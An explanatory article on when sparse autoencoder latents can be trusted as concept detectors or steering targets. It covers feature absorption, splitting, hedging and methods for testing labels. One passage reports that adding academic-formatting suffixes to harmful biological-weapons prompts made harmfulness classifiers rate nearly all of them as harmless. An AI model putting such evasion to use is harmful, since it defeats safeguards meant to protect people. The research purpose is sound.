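# When a sparse autoencoder latent can be trusted as a concept classifier or a steering target

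## What does it mean to use a latent as a classifier or a steering target?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rebuilds a language model's internal activations from a few active units in a set of thousands or millions. These units are latents, though many papers call them features. Many latents respond to something a person can name, such as a famous bridge, a bug in a program or a particular writing system.

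People use single latents for detection and steering. In detection, they run a text through the model and treat the latent's firing as a sign that the text contains some concept. In steering, they change the model's activations along the latent's direction during generation to change the output. A concept is the property a person wants to detect or control, and it is defined independently of any latent. A label is the short description that a person or a language model gives a latent, usually after looking at texts on which it fires. SAE training does not ensure that a latent labeled "biological weapons" fires on all and only the texts about biological weapons, or that steering with it makes a model write about them.

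### Activations, neurons and latents

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. Each layer computes something from this list and adds the result back to it. The list that the layers update is called the residual stream. Its value for one token at one layer is an activation, which is a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list.

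A single neuron, one unit inside a layer, is often polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated concepts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens or proper names, depending on context. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) developed in very small networks. On this account, a model has more concepts to store than it has dimensions, so it stores them as directions that are nearly at right angles to one another. A single neuron then lies partly along several of these directions. The concepts rarely interfere with one another because only a few are present in any one stretch of text. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still classes superposition as a hypothesis, since polysemantic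 neurons can also arise in networks that have enough neurons to give each concept its own.

If a concept corresponds to a direction, the length of an activation along that direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding more of the direction should make the model behave as if the concept were more present. Detection relies on the first property and steering on the second. Barez and colleagues treat this idea as a useful approximation for some concepts rather than a universal law, and cite several counterexamples.

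An SAE searches for such directions without labelled data. It has an encoder, which computes a value for every latent, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from those values. For an activation x, the value of latent i is

fᵢ(x) = σ(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

where wᵢ is the latent's encoder direction, bᵢ is a bias, and σ is a function that sets most values to zero. A latent fires when its value is above zero. The decoder then forms the reconstruction

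x̂ = f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + f_M(x)d_M + b_dec

where dᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i and b_dec is a constant vector. M, the total number of latents, is the width of the SAE, and the average number of latents active on a token is its L0. Training pushes x̂ towards x while keeping L0 low. The two aims conflict: as Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, point out, for a given training method and width it is typically impossible to make the code sparser without losing accuracy in the reconstruction.

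The choice of σ decides which latents stay active. ReLU keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. SAEs that use it usually need a penalty on the size of the latents' values to keep the code sparse, and the penalty also shrinks the values of latents that should be active. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent and keeps only values above it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues proposed it because the encoder often gives a slightly positive value when the latent's feature is absent. ReLU keeps these false positives, and lowering the bias to remove them makes the true positives too small. TopK keeps the k largest values on each token and sets the rest to zero. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) used it on GPT-4. TopK can set a latent to zero because other latents have larger values on the same token, even if the latent's own value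 before this step has not changed.

### A worked example

Suppose activations have two dimensions, and one latent of a ReLU SAE has encoder direction w = (0.8, 0.6), bias −1 and decoder direction d = (0.6, 0.8). On the activation x = (2, 1), the encoder computes 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 − 1 = 1.2, so the latent fires at 1.2. On x = (1, 0.2), it computes 0.8 + 0.12 − 1 = −0.08, which ReLU sets to 0. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 1.5 would output 0 for both activations.

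Steering the first point by 5 times the decoder direction adds (3, 4) to it, moving the activation from (2, 1) to (5, 5). This step uses only the decoder, while the latent's reading comes from the encoder, and the formulas do not require the two directions to match. Gao and colleagues initialize the encoder as a copy of the decoder, but the two can diverge during training. In the example they are close, with a cosine of 0.96, so steering by 5 raises the latent's reading by 4.8, from 1.2 to 6.

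A latent can work as a classifier but not as a steering target, or the reverse. Evidence that it fires in the right places is evidence about w and b. Whether adding d produces the concept in the model's output depends on d and on what the later layers compute from the altered activation.

### Where the practice comes from

The current practice goes back to Anthropic's work on its own models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) extracted interpretable latents from a one-layer language model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) did the same for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, using three SAEs trained on its middle layer, with about one million, four million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the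 latents in the largest SAE were dead, meaning they never fired on a sample of ten million tokens.

For a handful of latents, "Scaling Monosemanticity" tried to establish that the concept is reliably present when the latent fires and that intervening on the latent changes the model's behaviour accordingly. To test the first claim, the researchers had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade roughly 1,000 activations of each latent on a scale from irrelevant to a clean match. Strong activations matched the labels very well, but weak ones matched less well. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge latent fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. To test the second claim, they set that latent to ten times its highest natural value, and the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

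The team hand-picked these latents, which had straightforward labels, and did not present them as typical. The team had more trouble measuring whether a latent fires whenever its concept is present. They checked this only in a basic way, by confirming that the bridge latent fired on the opening of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. The paper's abstract lists as a remaining limitation the lack of rigorous methods for evaluating whether the latents faithfully capture the model's computations.

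### Detection

Using a latent as a classifier means picking a threshold t and counting the concept as present wherever fᵢ(x) > t. If t is zero, any activation counts. If weak activations are less specific to the concept, as they were in Claude 3 Sonnet, a higher threshold removes false alarms but misses faint instances.

Precision is the share of a latent's firings that are on instances of the concept, and recall is the share of the concept's instances on which the latent fires. Gao and colleagues mention a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". As a detector of the word "stop", it would have perfect precision but poor recall, because it doesn't fire on any other use of the word. Someone who looked only at the texts on which it fires would miss this problem, since they all contain "stop". Low recall can also come from feature absorption, in which a general latent doesn't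 fire on some instances of its concept because a more specific latent represents the general concept there.

A latent has a value on every token, but users mostly want one verdict on a whole message or document, so they need a rule for combining the values. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues compared two such rules while training classifiers, each combining many latents, to detect harmful questions about biological weapons. In their preliminary results, taking each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt worked better on synthetic prompts, while taking its value on the last token worked better on a dataset they call "human". With a single latent, the highest-value rule produces more false alarms on longer documents. If a latent misfires on one token in 10,000, independently each time, it will flag about 18% of irrelevant documents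 that are 2,000 tokens long.

The standard alternative to a latent is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on labelled activations. Its form is almost identical to one row of an SAE's encoder, since it also multiplies the activation by a direction, adds a bias and compares the result with a threshold. But a probe's direction is trained to separate examples of one concept from everything else in the labelled set, whereas a latent's encoder direction is trained to help rebuild activations across all kinds of text. Barez and colleagues therefore suggest that supervised methods such as probes may be more reliable when the concept is known in advance.

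You still need labelled data to find the right latent and set its threshold. Gao and colleagues did this for 61 classification tasks by fitting a one-variable logistic classifier to every latent and keeping the best one for each task. Their aim was to grade SAEs rather than to deploy detectors.

### Steering

Steering changes activations along dᵢ during generation. There are three common operations. Addition puts a fixed multiple of the decoder direction into the activation. Clamping forces the latent's value to a chosen number c, whatever it was before. Ablation removes the latent's contribution, which is the same as clamping it to zero. Applied to the two points of the worked example, they give:

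| Operation | Formula | From (2, 1) | From (1, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition of 5 | x + 5d | (5, 5) | (4, 4.2) |
| Clamping to 5 | x + (5 − f(x))d | (4.28, 4.04) | (4, 4.2) |
| Ablation | x − f(x)d | (1.28, 0.04) | (1, 0.2) |

Addition moves every activation by the same amount. Clamping upwards moves an activation furthest when the latent was inactive, whereas ablation leaves such an activation unchanged. In this example, the encoder still gives the latent a value of 0.048 at the point (1.28, 0.04) after ablation, because subtracting along d does not exactly cancel what the encoder measures along w.

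The clamping formula holds only if the rest of the activation stays the same. Templeton and colleagues ensured this by splitting each activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the remaining error, changing one latent in the reconstruction, and adding the error back. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) describes a common variant that replaces the whole activation with the altered reconstruction. This also brings the SAE's reconstruction error into the model, and the paper avoids this by adding the decoder direction directly.

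Steering strength also needs care. Templeton and colleagues typically had to clamp latents outside their natural range to get interesting results, and mostly tried values between −10 and 10 times the natural maximum. At around 100 times the maximum, the model usually broke down, for instance by repeating one token endlessly. A fixed coefficient is also a larger relative change where activations are shorter. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) adds a multiple of the unit-length decoder direction at every token of the prompt and the output. In a Qwen model, the average activation had a length of about 1,577 in the prompt and 840 in the generated text, so a coefficient of 1,000 amounts to 63% of the activation's length in the prompt and 119% in the generated text.

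People often choose which latent to steer by when it activates. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes comparing latents' activations on examples with and without the desired property, then adding or suppressing the direction of the latent that best distinguishes the two sets. The comparison tests the encoder, although the intervention uses the decoder. An output score tests the decoder's effect directly by measuring how far intervening on a latent promotes the tokens associated with it.

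You can also steer without an SAE by using the difference between a model's average activation on examples with a concept and its average on examples without it. Templeton and colleagues built such steering vectors for seven concepts, using one or two examples of each kind. Steering with latents worked for all seven concepts, while the vectors worked for two. But the team had chosen these concepts because steering with latents had already worked for them, and they expected that other methods might do as well or better with more examples.

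### What "safe to use" means

A latent is safe to use for a stated purpose when someone has measured its errors and side effects on the kind of inputs it will be used on, and they are tolerable for that purpose. By this definition, a latent can only be safe for a particular purpose and kind of input, and a convincing label is not enough to make it safe.

Take a latent with the label "biological weapons" and some invented figures. A historian has 10,000 documents, of which 500 concern biological weapons, and wants a first pile to read. The latent fires on 333 documents, and 300 of these are relevant. Its precision is 0.90 and its recall 0.60. The historian discards 33 documents after a glance and never sees 200 that would have been of interest. For someone who wants a good sample this is a bargain, and the latent passes. (For someone who needs a complete list it fails.)

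Now a company wants to block users' messages with the same latent. It receives a million messages a day, of which 100 seek help with biological weapons. Suppose, generously, that the latent's rates carry over, so it fires on 60% of the dangerous messages and on 33 in every 9,500 of the others. The filter would then block 60 dangerous messages, miss 40, and block about 3,500 harmless ones. Precision drops from 90% to under 2% because the concept is much rarer in the messages than in the archive.

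The rates may not carry over, either, since users can reword a message that the system has blocked. The historian doesn't have this problem, because the documents weren't written to evade a classifier. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues attached each of three suffixes, mostly requests for academic formatting, to 300 harmful prompts. Their latent-based and raw-activation classifiers both rated almost all of the 900 resulting prompts as harmless.

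What counts as a side effect of steering depends on its purpose. Clamping the Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its maximum activation showed that the latent influences behaviour. A travel company that wanted its assistant to mention the bridge more often could not use the same setting, because the assistant would claim to be the bridge.

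## Why does a latent with the right label miss some instances of its concept?

When a concept always comes with a more general one, an SAE can lower its L0 without losing accuracy by keeping the general concept's latent inactive. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) named this failure "feature absorption" and studied it on a simple concept, the first letter of a word.

### How sparsity produces absorption

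Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and "the word short" by orthogonal unit vectors u and v. The activation contains u + v on the token "short", which has both properties, and u but not v on other words that start with S.

An SAE could give one latent to each direction, so that both fire at 1 on "short" and reconstruct u + v exactly. The L1 penalty, which is the sum of the latents' values, would then be 2. If the second latent instead has the decoder direction (u + v)/√2, which also has length 1, it can reconstruct u + v exactly on its own by firing at √2, or about 1.41. The S latent can then stay at 0, and the penalty falls from 2 to 1.41.

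This saving doesn't make reconstruction worse. Every "short" starts with S, so the second latent never adds u where it doesn't belong, and the S latent still fires on all the other S-words. The S latent only needs an encoder that switches off for "short", and the encoder direction u − v does this. It gives 1 on an ordinary S-word and (u − v) · (u + v) = 1 − 1 = 0 on "short".

Chanin and colleagues prove that training can reach this state by small steps. They give the S latent the encoder direction u − δv and the "short" latent the decoder direction v + δu, where δ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). On "short" the S latent fires at 1 − δ, and the reconstruction is

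(1 − δ)u + (v + δu) = u + v

for every δ. The average penalty meanwhile falls at a constant rate, equal to the probability that the two features occur together. Their proof lets the second decoder direction grow longer than 1, so the cost on "short" falls all the way to 1. If every decoder direction must have length 1, the cost is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²). This also falls with every increase in δ, from 2 to 1.41.

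Training also favors absorption in SAEs without an L1 penalty. A TopK SAE can use only a fixed number of latents on each token, and absorption frees one to reconstruct something else. In small simulations, Chanin and colleagues found absorption in both L1 SAEs and a batch version of TopK.

One of these simulations isolates the cause, using four features at right angles in a 50-dimensional space and an SAE with four latents. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four. The researchers then allowed feature 1 to fire only when feature 0 did, without changing how often feature 1 fired. The latent for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, and the decoder direction for feature 1 now contained both features. The SAE still perfectly recovered the other two features, which remained independent.

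### The effect on recall

If a latent fires on every word that starts with S except "short", and on nothing else, its recall depends on how often "short" appears. When "short" makes up 5% of S-words, recall is 95%. On a forum about short selling, it might make up 40%, and recall would be 60%. Precision is 100% in both cases, and the latent and its threshold are the same. Recall measured on general text is therefore little help in predicting recall on a specialised archive without knowing which words the latent misses.

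As with the "stop" unit, reading the texts on which the latent fires doesn't reveal the gap. A sensitivity test uses new texts similar to those, so it can also miss the gap if few of the new texts contain "short".

Absorption can also be partial. In the simulation above, each feature always fired at exactly 1. When Chanin and colleagues let the strength of the general feature vary a little, its latent sometimes fired weakly instead of falling silent:

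| General feature | Specific feature | Value of the general latent |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | absent | 1.00 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Raising the threshold to remove false alarms can also remove true instances. In this simulation, a threshold of 0.5 would reject every instance where the specific feature is present, even though the general feature is also present at or near full strength.

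The hierarchy does not have to be strict either. When the specific feature appeared without the general one 5% of the time, the general latent still fired at only 0.67 on inputs with both features.

### The effect on steering

Absorption damages a different part of each of the two latents. In the S latent it damages the encoder, but the decoder direction is still u. Adding that direction pushes every token towards "starts with S", including tokens on which the latent does not activate.

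Ablating the S latent, however, changes nothing on "short", because the latent does not fire there, so the concept remains. Ablating a "biological weapons" latent to keep the subject out of a model's answers could fail in the same way wherever a latent for one particular weapons programme has absorbed the general concept.

Clamping is uneven for the same reason. If you clamp the S latent to 5, an ordinary S-word has 5 units of u, but "short" has 6 because the other latent already supplies one.

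The "short" latent's encoder makes it fire only on the word "short", but its decoder direction contains both "short" and "starts with S". Adding 5 times that direction adds about 3.5 units of each concept, and ablating the latent on "short" removes both.

### The first-letter study

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. They used the residual stream SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. They tested single tokens made of English letters. For each token, they gave the model a few examples of words with their first letters, asked for the token's first letter, and recorded the activation at the token.

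For each letter, they trained a linear probe on 80% of the tokens and kept the rest for testing. They then evaluated the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe. In most cases, one or two latents were clearly more similar to it than the others. Choosing the latent by how well it classified the tokens gave nearly identical results, so the selection method does not explain the latents' errors.

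No SAE matched the probes on F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. First-letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with a low L0, and low precision and high recall in SAEs with a high L0. The average F1 across letters was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in layers 0 to 12 and about 50 to 100 in layers 13 to 25. The researchers warn against treating these ranges as optimal, because the best L0 varies by letter. Rare letters such as Z had their highest F1 at the lowest L0, while others had theirs at around 30 to 50. Someone who chooses an SAE by its average F1 may therefore still get a poor latent for the concept they need.

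One layer 3 SAE, with an L0 of 59, contains an example of absorption. Its latent 6510 appears to detect words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It does not fire on "short", although the probe classifies the word correctly and the model can output its first letter. Latent 1085 fires instead, as it does on other forms of the word such as "SHORT".

The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe direction, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the activation.

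To test whether the model uses this component, the researchers ablated latents one at a time and measured the change in the model's score for the correct letter relative to its average score for the other letters. Ablating latent 1085 lowered this relative score by more than 6, while the effects of all other latents were well below 0.5. When they removed the probe direction from latent 1085 and repeated the test, its effect almost disappeared. This is strong evidence that the model uses the S component inside the "short" latent to identify the first letter of "short".

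The team then counted such cases across SAEs, using tokens that the probe classified correctly but on which none of the main latents for the letter activated. A token counted as absorbed if the latent with the largest ablation effect was at least slightly aligned with the probe and its effect exceeded the next latent's by 1.0 or more. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including their own SAEs for small Qwen and Llama models, and the rate was higher in wider and sparser SAEs.

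The measured absorption rate is probably too low, because it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several latents share the general concept. The measurement also stops at layer 17, because at around layer 18 Gemma-2-2B moves the information about the first letter from the word to the position where it will answer, and ablating latents at the word no longer has much effect.

In a steering experiment in the same study, the researchers tried to swap one first letter for another by setting the latent for the true letter to zero and the latent for a random letter to its average value on words with that first letter. With the best SAEs, in layers 7 to 9, this edit changed the model's answer substantially on average, but it worked completely on some tokens and had no effect on others. Absorption could produce this pattern, since zeroing a latent does nothing on tokens where it is already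 zero. Editing worked best at an L0 of 75 to 150, while classification in the early layers worked best at 25 to 50, so the best SAE for detecting a letter may not be the best one for editing it.

### What the SAEBench absorption score measures

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of eight evaluations for SAEs, adapted this measurement so that it works at every layer and includes partial absorption. They replaced ablation with geometry. The calculation has four steps:

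1. Train a probe for each first letter, and call its direction, scaled to length 1, p.
2. Find the letter's main latents. Start with the best single latent, and add the next one as long as it raises the F1 of a combined classifier by more than 0.03.
3. For each test token that the probe classifies correctly, add up how much the main latents contribute along p. Call this sum M. A latent's contribution is its value times the dot product of its decoder direction with p.
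4. If M is smaller than the length of the model's activation along p, add up the positive contributions of the other latents. Call this sum A. The token's absorption score is A / (A + M). If M is not smaller, the score is 0.

Suppose the activation has length 10 along p, and the main latents contribute 6 of this and other latents contribute 3. The score is 3/(6 + 3), or 0.33. On "short", where the main latent is inactive, the score is 1. An SAE's score is the average over all test tokens that the probe classifies correctly, and SAEBench reports 1 minus this average so that higher is better.

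The score is not a miss rate, because an average of 0.05 could come from a latent that doesn't fire on 5% of tokens or from one that fires on every token while other latents supply 5% of the concept each time. Only the first latent loses recall at a threshold of zero. The default settings also don't limit the number of absorbing latents or set a minimum for their contribution, so small accidental overlaps with the probe direction count as absorption.

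The larger limitation is that the test covers only first-letter concepts, using entries in the model's vocabulary as test items. A good score is therefore weak evidence about a "biological weapons" latent, because that concept can depend on a whole passage and may have subtypes unlike any found in spelling. Each vocabulary entry also counts once, however often it occurs in real text, so the average would not show that a latent misses the most common relevant word in an archive. Applying the same formula to another concept would require labelled examples and a probe for that concept.

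The score is more useful for comparing SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues trained seven kinds of SAE with widths from about 4,000 to 65,000, and absorption worsened with width in every kind, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. A Matryoshka SAE has nested groups of latents, and each group must reconstruct the activation without the latents outside it. So a general latent in the smallest group has to fire on "short" if that group has no latent for the word itself. A higher L0 also reduced absorption.

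### Splitting

A latent can also miss instances because of feature splitting, in which the SAE divides a concept among several latents. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of "punctuation marks" splitting into latents for commas, periods and question marks, with no latent left for punctuation in general.

Chanin and colleagues found that an SAE at layer 0 of Gemma-2-2B splits the concept "starts with L" across two latents. Latent 7112 fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l", and latent 7657 fires on tokens that start with a capital "L". Either one alone detects the letter poorly. Using both raised F1 by about 0.08, and each further latent added less than 0.01.

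Splitting is easier to handle than absorption because a person can describe what each latent covers. If a concept is split between two latents, a user can count it as present when either fires, and can ablate both to remove it. With absorption, the missing instances may be spread over many specific latents whose labels don't mention the general concept, so a person looking for "starts with S" has little reason to check a latent labelled "short".

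### Hedging

Absorption gets worse as SAEs get wider, but narrower SAEs have a different problem. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Feature Hedging* that an SAE with too few latents for all the model's features mixes correlated features into the latents it has.

Suppose an SAE has only one latent, and the model it is trained on has two features at right angles, "dog" and "poodle". "Dog" appears alone on 30% of inputs, both appear on 10%, and neither appears on the rest. A latent that represents "dog" perfectly leaves out the poodle component on 10% of inputs, for an average squared error of 0.10. A latent that points mostly towards "dog" (0.96) and partly towards "poodle" (0.29) makes a small error when "dog" appears alone, but reduces the error when both appear. Its average squared error is about 0.07, so training moves the latent towards this mixture.

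Reconstruction error causes hedging, whereas sparsity causes absorption. Hedging changes both the encoder and the decoder, so it makes a latent worse for detection and steering. It can occur when features are correlated, even if they don't form a hierarchy.

Negative correlations between features can make a latent miss instances of its concept. When two features rarely occurred together, the latent for one acquired a negative component of the other, and a stronger sparsity penalty did not remove it. Such a latent fires more weakly on inputs that contain both features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, imagine a "French poetry" latent with a negative component of "Harry Potter". A French poem about Harry Potter might then leave the latent below its threshold, and steering towards French poetry would also push the model away from Harry Potter.

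The hedging study measured hedging by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE and continuing the training. If the old latents had encoded parts of features that lacked their own latents, their decoder directions should shift along the directions of the new latents. On Gemma-2-2B, this shift was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but some hedging remained even at a width of 65,536. Hedging is worse in Matryoshka SAEs than in ordinary ones because their inner groups act like very narrow SAEs. Widening an SAE therefore reduces hedging but increases absorption.

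### The wrong L0

The SAE's L0 can cause the same kind of mixing even when the SAE has enough latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed this with simulated activations for which they knew the average number of active features, which they call the true L0.

In the smallest simulation, five features had a true L0 of 2, and an SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered them. Another SAE started at the correct solution but had an L0 of 1.8, and training moved it away from that solution. Its latents took on positive components of features that tended to occur with their own. In a second version of the simulation, the latents took on negative components of features that tended not to occur with their own.

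A larger simulation with 50 features and a true L0 of 11 shows why users can't spot mixed latents from reconstruction quality. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had the wrong latents, yet its mean squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the true features. An L0 that was too low affected every latent, while one that was too high also produced mixed latents but left many correct.

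To check whether an SAE's L0 is right, the researchers propose training SAEs at different values of L0 and measuring the average absolute cosine between pairs of decoder directions in each. This average rises when latents absorb pieces of the same features, because their directions become more similar. In the simulations, it was lowest at the true L0. On Gemma-2-2B, the L0 they chose with this check also gave the best results when they used a few latents to classify labelled text. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs have an L0 that is too low. This conclusion is less certain than the simulation results because nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, but it fits the first-letter study, in which low L0 went with low recall.

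### How well latents classify features that are known

Nobody has a full list of a language model's features, so we can't easily tell how much of a latent's poor recall comes from the SAE. The model might not represent the concept as a single direction. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) removed this uncertainty by generating activations from 16,384 known directions in a 768-dimensional space.

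Each artificial activation is the sum of its active features, 34 on average. Some features are common and most are rare, as with words. About two thirds belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature can fire only if its parent does. Others are correlated, and the directions overlap because there are far more features than dimensions. The researchers trained five kinds of SAE with 4,096 latents each. They deliberately used fewer latents than features because they expect SAEs for language models to have fewer latents than features too. They matched each latent to the feature closest to its decoder direction and counted the feature as detected whenever the latent fired.

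The best SAEs were Matryoshka SAEs, with an average F1 of about 0.88. If precision and recall are equal, a latent with that score misses about 12 of every 100 instances of its concept, and about 12 of every 100 firings are false alarms. Probes trained on the same kind of data reached an average F1 of 0.974, with a recall of 0.968. A higher L0 raised recall and lowered precision, as it did in the Gemma Scope SAEs.

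The comparison is not quite even, because the probes had labels for the features they were tested on, which were the 4,096 most common, whereas each latent was scored on whichever feature it resembled most. Still, the probes show that a linear classifier could detect those features. The researchers conclude that current SAEs are the bottleneck, since every feature in the data is a direction. They acknowledge that they don't know how much hierarchy, correlation and overlap would match a real model, so 0.88 is not an estimate of the F1 of a latent in Gemma or Claude.

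### Why a correct dictionary is not enough

All the failures so far involve mixed decoder directions or concepts that have no latent of their own. But an SAE's latents can have the wrong values even when it has learned exactly the right set of decoder directions (its dictionary) and reconstructs every activation perfectly. *Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* (Fumero, 2026, ICLR workshop) starts from this problem.

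A latent can miss its concept even when the SAE's dictionary is correct. Suppose three concepts have the directions a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (0.71, 0.71). An input that contains only a and b gives the activation (1, 1). The SAE can reconstruct this exactly by firing the latents for a and b at 1 each, or by firing the latent for c alone at 1.41. The second reconstruction is sparser, but it misses the two concepts that are present and includes one that is absent.

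The example depends on c lying close to a and b. Likewise, the theory gives an upper bound on the error in the latents' values that depends on how sparse the code is and how much the dictionary's directions overlap. It also gives a lower bound, which comes from instability between the encoder and decoder. An added term in the training objective is meant to reduce this instability by making the latents' values more self-consistent. Recovery improved in experiments on synthetic and real data, but this doesn't show that the values become accurate enough for any particular use.

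Other theoretical work attributes part of the problem to the encoder. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that finding the right sparse values is difficult even with a fixed, known dictionary, and suggests that an SAE's encoder, a single linear step followed by a simple cutoff, may be too weak for the task. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues) argues that standard SAEs generally fail to recover the true features because some of those features shrink or vanish.

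A more powerful encoder does not necessarily make latents better classifiers. SynthSAEBench includes Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next. They had the best reconstruction of the five kinds of SAE tested but classified the known features poorly. Packing the features into fewer dimensions, which made their directions overlap more, further improved these SAEs' reconstruction but lowered their F1.

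## How can a label be checked before the latent is trusted to detect anything?

People usually choose a latent by its label, and most labels are made the same way. A program runs a large corpus through the model, records where each latent fires, and cuts out short passages around its strongest activations. A language model then reads these passages, with the firing tokens marked, and summarizes what they have in common.

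These passages can't reveal what the latent misses. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 texts about biological weapons, and two latents fire as follows:

| | Latent A | Latent B |
|---|---|---|
| Texts on which it fires | 200 | 1,000 |
| Of these, about biological weapons | 196 | 980 |
| Precision | 98% | 98% |
| Recall | 19.6% | 98% |

Both latents will probably get the label "biological weapons". If the labelling model reads 15 of the firing texts, chosen at random, the chance that all 15 are about biological weapons is 73% for latent A and 74% for latent B. Reading all 200 of latent A's texts would reveal its four false alarms but none of the 804 texts it missed. To measure the misses, someone has to collect texts about biological weapons without using the latent, then count how many make it fire. This is slow when the concept is rare. A random sample of 1,000 texts from a corpus of 100,000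 will contain only about ten on the subject.

### The automated interpretability score

Researchers often check labels with an automated interpretability score, which measures how well a language model can predict a latent's firing from its label. The SAEBench version by Karvonen and colleagues works like this:

1. For each latent, collect 12 passages around its strongest activations, 7 around its other activations, and 10 at random.
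2. Show GPT-4o-mini ten of the strongest passages and five of the others, with the firing tokens marked, and ask for a label.
3. Shuffle the remaining 14 passages (two of the strongest, two of the others and the ten random ones) and remove the marks.
4. Give a judge model the label and these 14 passages, and ask which of them make the latent fire.
5. The score is the share of the 14 passages that the judge gets right.

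A judge that always answers "none" will score about 71%, because the ten random passages rarely make the latent fire. A score above 90% means the judge made at most one mistake. But the random passages are mostly unrelated to the label, so even with a vague label, a judge can tell them from the passages that make the latent fire.

The score is also a weak measure of recall. Latent A misses 804 texts that contain its concept, four fifths of the total. In the corpus of 100,000 texts, there is only an 8% chance that the ten random passages include one of them. If one does appear, the judge will wrongly predict that the latent fires, and the score will drop by 7 points. In the other 92% of tests, the misses don't lower the score.

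Weak activations are underrepresented too. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) explains that passages outside the strongest group are sampled in proportion to activation, so a passage with an activation of 10 is ten times as likely to enter the test as one with an activation of 1.

### Weak activations

A detector with a threshold of zero also relies on activations too weak to have influenced the label. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) tested whether weak activations follow a recognisable pattern, without using labels. Paulo and Belrose divided each latent's activations into ten groups by strength. An evaluator saw four texts from one group and an "intruder" on which the latent did not fire, and had to pick out the intruder. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

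The researchers took the test themselves on 105 latents from SmolLM2, a small language model. They found the intruder 64% of the time overall and 78% when the other texts came from the strongest activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven. On the most interpretable latents, their accuracy stayed above 75% even in the groups with the weakest activations, so a user can't tell whether a latent's weak activations are noise without checking that latent.

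In another version of the test, the latent fired on all five texts, but the intruder came from a different strength group. If latents fired for the same reason at every strength, the evaluator could only guess, and would be right about 20% of the time. When four texts came from the strongest group and the intruder from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B found the intruder 51% of the time. Weak activations therefore often occur on a different kind of text from the strong ones behind the label. Before using a latent, it makes sense to read texts from just above the intended threshold as well as the top examples, and to measure precision separately for each group.

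The study also compared automated scores with the human results. In detection scoring, the kind of scoring SAEBench uses, a judge decides whether a latent fires anywhere in a passage. These scores had a correlation of only 0.48 with human accuracy on the intruder test. The correlation was 0.77 when the judge was asked whether the latent fires on one marked token.

### Near misses

A harder test uses near misses, texts that resemble examples of the concept but aren't examples of it. For "biological weapons", these could be texts about vaccine research, chemical weapons or crop diseases. A latent that fires on many of them will have poor precision in an archive full of such texts, even if it almost never fires on random web pages.

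*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested labels by giving three people a label and two texts with similar meanings, one that strongly activated the latent and one that did not activate it at all. Each person tried to pick the activating text for 50 latents. With the default labels from Neuronpedia, a public website for looking up latents, they picked correctly for 31 of the 50 on average, while guessing would give 25. You would expect this score if the labels were enough to identify the right text for 12 latents and people guessed on the other 38. Labels that Claude wrote raised the average to about 41.

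*CE-Bench* (2025) also uses contrasting texts, but without a language model as judge. It compares latents' activations on curated pairs of stories.

### Texts written from the label alone

In a label-to-text test, a language model uses only the label to write new texts that should activate the latent. If many of these texts don't activate it, the label may be too broad or wrong.

He and colleagues had a model write ten sentences for each label. A sentence counted as a success if it pushed the latent's activation above half of its recorded maximum. They tested 300 latents in each of six layers, using two layers from each of three models. Sentences based on the default Neuronpedia labels, which GPT-4o-mini wrote, succeeded between 16% and 38% of the time, depending on the layer.

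Half the maximum is a strict requirement, since a detector could use a much lower threshold. But the default labels also failed an easier test for 30% to 62% of the latents, depending on the layer. To pass, five sentences written from the label only had to activate the latent more, on average, than five unrelated sentences.

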